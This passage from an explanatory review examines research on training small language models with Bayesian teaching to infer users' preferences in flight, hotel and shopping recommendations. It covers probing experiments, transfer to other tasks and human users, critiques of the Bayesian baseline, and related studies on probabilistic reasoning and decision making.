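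Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped the injected beliefs between the two trained versions. Beliefs from Bayes-taught Gemma raised oracle-taught Gemma's score from 0.52 to 0.61, so the oracle-taught version can respond at least a little to a belief about the user. Beliefs from oracle-taught Gemma lowered Bayes-taught Gemma's score from 0.77 to 0.61.

If oracle-taught Gemma differed only in the quality of its beliefs, it should have reached about 0.77 when given the better ones. It fell short, so it also seems to make less use of beliefs. But some of the shortfall may come from the transfer itself, since the two versions of Gemma could encode the same belief in slightly different ways.

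### From beliefs to choices

The last test replaces Gemma's way of choosing with the Assistant's. Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the average weight for each feature from the decoded beliefs and scored the flights with those weights. For Bayes-taught Gemma, the resulting picks agreed with the Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemma's own picks. For oracle-taught Gemma, the figures were 78% and 69%.

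So a perfect choice rule barely improves Bayes-taught Gemma's accuracy, while oracle-taught Gemma contains information that its recommendations don't reflect. This fits the first study, where replacing each model's own picks with picks based on its ratings slightly raised accuracy for oracle-taught Gemma (from 61% to 64%) and slightly lowered it for Bayes-taught Gemma (from 76% to 72%).

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". The first half of that conclusion holds only for beliefs that a linear probe can read. If Gemma's activations contain better estimates in another form, the 86% figure overstates how well the model uses them.

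The source of the remaining gap to the Assistant is also unclear. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute it to the model's beliefs in their discussion, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest it comes from noise in other parts of the process, such as how Gemma represents the flights on offer.

Gemma also seems to form its beliefs differently from the Assistant, which updates after every round. The same posterior follows from combining all the choices at once:

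$$q_n(\theta)\propto q_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(o^*_i\mid\theta,\mathcal{O}_i)$$

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested two ways Bayes-taught Gemma might use earlier rounds by blocking the flow of information between parts of the conversation. When Gemma could look back at all the earlier choices but not build up an estimate from round to round, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 68%. When it could only pass information from one round to the next, agreement fell to 56%. Blocking the same number of tokens at random left agreement near chance. Gemma appears to depend more on looking back over the whole conversation than on keeping a running estimate, but neither alone accounts for its performance.

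### Other models and tasks

The evidence that the models use their beliefs is much less convincing outside Gemma. Injecting a belief had a smaller effect on Bayes-taught Llama and almost none on Bayes-taught Qwen. Yet probes could extract beliefs from Qwen, and applying the Assistant's choice rule to those beliefs gave 80% agreement, 7 points more than Qwen's own picks. Qwen therefore contains useful information about the user that it can't express as ratings and may not fully use.

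An edit designed for Gemma may not suit Qwen. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) tested the same Qwen model, without Bayesian teaching, on a simpler counting task. It found that the model kept an almost perfectly readable count of what had appeared in its input, and that patching this count with a different method changed the model's predictions.

The follow-up covers only small models that answer immediately. It also covers only the flight task, so it does not show whether the trained models would represent a user's taste in hotels in the same way.

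Reasoning models may work differently. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to find a key and reach a goal. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to go that way. The researchers estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. This loss was about 40% smaller after the model had reasoned. Probes read the model's position less accurately after the reasoning than before, so its beliefs had not become sharper.

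Inserting the model's written reasoning from one decision into another strongly redirected its actions, while editing its activations had limited effect. For such models, the written reasoning may be a better place than the activations to test which beliefs drive a choice.

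## Whether the skill carries over to other tasks and to human users

Bayes-taught models, which had trained only on flights, also recommended hotels and shopping products much better than the original models. With human users, the benefit was smaller and didn't appear for every model. All of these tests involve working out someone's tastes from their choices, in conversations with almost the same wording. The results are good evidence that the skill extends to new products, but weak evidence that the models learned to reason under uncertainty in general.

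### Flights, hotels and shopping

The test closest to training was the flight task with two to eight features instead of four. The new features included layover duration, cancellation policy and number of bags. Each extra feature multiplies the number of possible reward functions by five, from 25 with two features to about 390,000 with eight, so Qiu and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 simulated users for each version. Both kinds of fine-tuning raised accuracy considerably, and Bayesian teaching raised it more. Extra features make the task harder even for the Bayesian Assistant, and the trained models fell only moderately further behind it as features were added.

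The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with 624 simulated users and four features: distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. The two tasks differ only in what the features represent, and price appears in both.

The shopping task is a bigger change. It uses real products from WebShop, a simulated online store, each with a title and a description of up to 800 characters. A user has goals such as "gluten free" or "memory foam, solid wood", and prefers the product whose text best matches them. The products have no short list of features to weight, so an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the models on shopping conversations.

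| Task and model | Original | Oracle-taught | Bayes-taught | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Assistant) |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% (Assistant) |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% (Assistant) |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% (trained on shopping) |
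| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% (trained on shopping) |

In the final round, the Bayes-taught models' accuracy was 9 or 10 points lower on hotels than on flights, and they kept between 65% and 74% of their improvement over the original models. The Assistant's final-round accuracy was 81% on both tasks, so hotels aren't inherently harder, and the drop is a loss in transfer.

On the shopping task, Bayesian teaching beat oracle teaching by 12 points for Gemma and 7 for Llama. Qwen's 3-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.282). Oracle teaching on flights raised Qwen's accuracy by 23 points in shopping but only 16 on flights. This is odd, because better inference about preferences would normally help most on the task used for training. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from something simpler, such as getting used to this kind of conversation.

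The scores after one round help explain why training on shopping itself worked so much better. Models trained that way already scored 72% to 76%, 3 points more than the Bayes-taught models reached after five rounds. A single choice reveals little about a user, so the shopping-trained models must have learned facts about the store, such as which goals are common or which words in a description matter. They gained 8 or 9 points over the remaining rounds, while the Bayes-taught models gained 10 to 14. The Bayes-taught models seem to have lacked knowledge of the store more than the ability to learn from feedback.

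In the shopping task, the original Gemma gained 8 points over the rounds and the original Llama gained 9, although Gemma had gained nothing on flights. Without special training, both models could evidently learn something from a user's choices when the clues were words in a description.

### Predicting the choices of 500 people

Real people may choose inconsistently, and some tastes are much more common than others. To test the models under these conditions, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their preference for each flight feature, then chose a flight from each of five option sets, with instructions to follow those ratings. The models received the recorded choices as feedback, one round at a time, but never talked to these people, so the experiment can't show how people would react to the recommendations.

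The original models did surprisingly well with human users. Gemma was right about 60% of the time, but only 37% of the time with simulated users. Most participants preferred cheap flights, so a model could guess well without learning anything about the individual. As a check, Qiu and colleagues tested the original Gemma on only those simulated users whose weights matched some participant's ratings, and it again scored about 60%.

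The Bayes-taught and oracle-taught models improved over the rounds, while the original models did not. Bayes-taught models consistently beat oracle-taught ones, but they beat the original models only in some model families. With at most four earlier choices to learn from, it is hard to beat an assistant that simply assumes common tastes.

The participants' choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, which limits the accuracy of any method based on those ratings. The original Gemma, given no information about the individual, was about as accurate as a prediction from that person's own ratings.

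Qiu and colleagues describe the mismatch as inconsistency, but the ratings are also a crude measure of what people want. One step on the study's price scale is $90, and one step on its duration scale is about two hours. Someone who strongly prefers both cheap and short flights gets equal weights for the two, which implies they would pay about $90 to save two hours. A person who gives the same ratings but would pay $200 looks inconsistent even if they always choose carefully.

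For the 40% of participants with at least four matching choices out of five, every model did better, and Bayes-taught Gemma's lead over the original grew. Qiu and colleagues also kept the human choices as feedback but tested the models on 100 new option sets, with the right answers calculated from each person's ratings. The original Gemma started ahead but got worse with feedback, while Bayes-taught Gemma finished best. This test gives better evidence of learning than the main one, but it measures how well a model recovers people's ratings, not how well it predicts their choices.

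### Is the Assistant a fair standard?

Bayes-taught models were more accurate than the Assistant with human users. Bayes-taught Gemma also beat it with simulated users who picked a flight other than their favorite between 10% and 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, which are programs that follow explicit rules. This evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it comes from a comparison with one symbolic model, the Assistant, which assumes that users never make mistakes.

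Under that assumption, a single choice that departs from the user's true reward function rules that function out for good. If departures are independent and make up 10% of choices, this happens in 41% of five-round conversations. If they make up 40%, the rate at which participants' choices departed from their ratings, it happens in about 92%. The choices can also rule out every reward function, in which case the update formula divides by zero.

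A Bayesian program can easily allow for mistakes. If users pick one of the two wrong flights with probability $\varepsilon$, the likelihood becomes

$$p(o^*\mid\theta,\mathcal{O})=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if }\theta\text{ ranks }o^*\text{ highest}\\ \varepsilon/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the user in the two-feature example has the weights (1, 1) and should have chosen flight C, but picks B by mistake. The Assistant gives (1, 1) a probability of zero from then on, but with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, the probability only falls from 12.5% to about 3%. Each later choice that fits (1, 1) but not another set of weights multiplies the odds of (1, 1) against that set by eight, so the program can recover.

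Even if the Assistant rules out the true reward function, similar ones may remain and lead to the same recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues expected the Assistant to mostly recover from one random choice by the fifth round. They found that one random choice did not significantly change how often the trained versions of Gemma agreed with the Assistant, but three lowered agreement. However, agreement is a poor measure of robustness here because random choices can mislead the Assistant itself.

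With human users, the Assistant also had the wrong prior, because it treated a taste for expensive flights as no less likely than a taste for cheap ones. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian program whose prior reflects which tastes are common and which allows for mistakes. That program might well outperform a Bayes-taught model. But Bayes-taught Gemma did better than the Assistant that taught it when the Assistant's assumptions were wrong, which is useful in practice. Perhaps Gemma never learned to rule out possibilities as completely as the Assistant does.

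Even with perfectly consistent users, the Assistant isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy, although Qiu and colleagues call it "the best performance that we can possibly expect from any system". In the two-feature example, it recommends X even though the user is twice as likely to choose Y. To be right as often as possible, a program should recommend the flight that is most likely to be the user's favorite:

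$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o}\sum_{\theta:\,o^*(\mathcal{O},\theta)=o}q(\theta)$$

Here $o^*(\mathcal{O},\theta)$ is the flight that a user with weights $\theta$ would choose. In the example, this rule picks Y. It is reasonable for the Assistant to aim for a high average score if a bad flight is much worse than a second-best one, but final-round accuracy counts only exact matches.

Averaging also gives more influence to users with larger weights. A user with weights of 1 and −1 has twice the influence on the average of one with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, though both would always choose the same flights. How much accuracy the Assistant loses in the full task is unknown and could be small, but a model could score above 81% without violating the laws of probability.

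### How far the conclusion reaches

Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models can "learn reasoning skills from examples and generalize those skills to new domains". Van Steenkiste and Linzen use stronger wording, including "entirely different domains" and "cross-domain reasoning".

The conversations are much less varied. In all three tasks, the user asks for help selecting the best flights, hotels or product, mentions having fixed preferences, and tells the model to figure them out. Each round offers three numbered options, and the feedback has the same wording apart from the name of the product. A model could do fairly well in all three tasks by looking for what the user's past choices had in common and recommending the most similar option, but that method would not help it revise the probability of a disease after a test result.

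Familiarity with the format can't fully explain the improvement on hotels, because oracle-taught models trained on the same format and still did 9 to 13 points worse. Bayesian teaching therefore taught something extra that carried over, but that could be a better way of inferring preferences from choices rather than a general grasp of probability.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about a similar kind of transfer. The researchers trained a model to estimate which of six possible rankings of the items matched its bargaining partner's preferences, then tested it on a second bargaining game without further training. Its Brier score, which measures error in probabilities, was 0.144, compared with 0.161 for a simple rule-based program. Renaming the items lowered the model's error to 0.134, so part of the difficulty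 lay in the wording. The paper claims only "limited generalization", to games that also have a small set of possible rankings.

### Training on other kinds of inference

More varied training might produce a more general skill. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent almost 15,000 situations and write a small probabilistic program for each. One situation might involve estimating a player's rank among 100 athletes from a description of a few matches. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on those probabilities.

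The fine-tuned Llama came closer to the programs' answers on sports situations with patterns of wins and losses that were not in the training data. It also came closer to human judgments, with $R^2$ rising from 0.51 to 0.78. A version trained only on sports improved on healthcare too. But the healthcare situations closely resemble tournaments, with one group of patients "responding better" than another, so the same objection applies to this transfer as to the step from flights to hotels.

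A harder test used the flight study's own data, which differ in subject and format from the new training data. Llama became less overconfident but learned almost nothing more about what the user wanted. Its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. The average negative log probability of the right answer, where lower is better, fell from 2.91 to 1.25. That is still worse than the score of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, that a model would get by always giving each of the three flights a probability of one third.

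After the training, Llama's average error in estimating real-world quantities fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On five standard multiple-choice tests, its accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, but its confidence matched its accuracy much better. Simply rescaling a model's confidence achieved much of the same improvement without the training, though combining the two usually worked best.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Llama did better after training on the full set of probabilities than on the average answer alone. Training on single random draws from the programs gave lower accuracy than training on the full probabilities, even though the same compute can produce hundreds of times more examples that way. This fits the idea that noise in the right answers held back the oracle-taught models, although it comes from a different task.

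Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated forming a belief from acting on it. In one of their tasks, a model reads weather observations, states the probability of serious hail, and decides whether to issue a warning. The prompt for the decision gives the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $L(a,p)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ when the probability of hail is $p$. The avoidable cost of the model's decision then has two parts:

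$$R=\big[L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)\big]+\big[L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)\big]$$

Here $p^*$ is the correct probability, $a^*$ the best action, $\hat a$ the model's action, and $a^{\hat p}$ the action that its stated probability $\hat p$ implies. Suppose the loss is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed storm, and the correct probability of a storm is 40%. The expected loss is then 1.8 for warning and 2.8 for not warning. If the model states 20%, its estimate implies that it should not warn, so the first bracket is 1. If it warns anyway, the second bracket is −1, and it has taken the best action despite its wrong estimate.

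Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying text to copy. They rewarded accurate probabilities, good decisions, or each in half of the examples. The table shows the change in avoidable loss when the model decided without first stating a probability. A loss of 1 is the worst possible mistake.

| Task | Rewarded for | Cost of wrong probabilities | Total avoidable cost |
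|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of past cases | Probabilities | −0.045 | −0.031 |
| Tables of past cases | Decisions | −0.013 | −0.015 |
| Tables of past cases | Both | −0.048 | −0.042 |
| Hail warnings | Probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 |
| Hail warnings | Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 |
| Hail warnings | Both | −0.136 | −0.159 |
| Clinical notes | Probabilities | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Clinical notes | Decisions | −0.035 | −0.180 |
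| Clinical notes | Both | −0.069 | −0.153 |

In the hail and clinical-note tasks, better probabilities barely improved decisions, and when decisions did improve, the probabilities improved only slightly. But in the flight study, practice at recommending flights clearly improved Gemma's and Llama's ratings of the user's tastes. The hail and clinical results are a reason not to expect a similar improvement in every task.

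The format of the conversation also mattered. Sun and colleagues trained another version to state a probability and then act on it in the same conversation. Its avoidable cost on hail warnings fell by 0.122 when the test followed that format, but by only 0.008 when the model had to decide without first stating a probability. No one has tested the Bayes-taught models with such a change of format, and their hotel and shopping conversations follow the pattern of their training.

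Sun and colleagues found transfer within a task. Models trained on some cost ratios made better decisions with new ones, and improvements on the clinical task carried over to a version with a third option, deferring the decision. But they trained a separate model for each task and left transfer between subjects to future work.

They also tested newer models without extra training. On tables with at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly mistakes when they could reason first. With five features, their avoidable cost was only about 0.02. Filbry and colleagues also found large gains from reasoning, so current models may need less help with explicit probability problems than the small models Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned.
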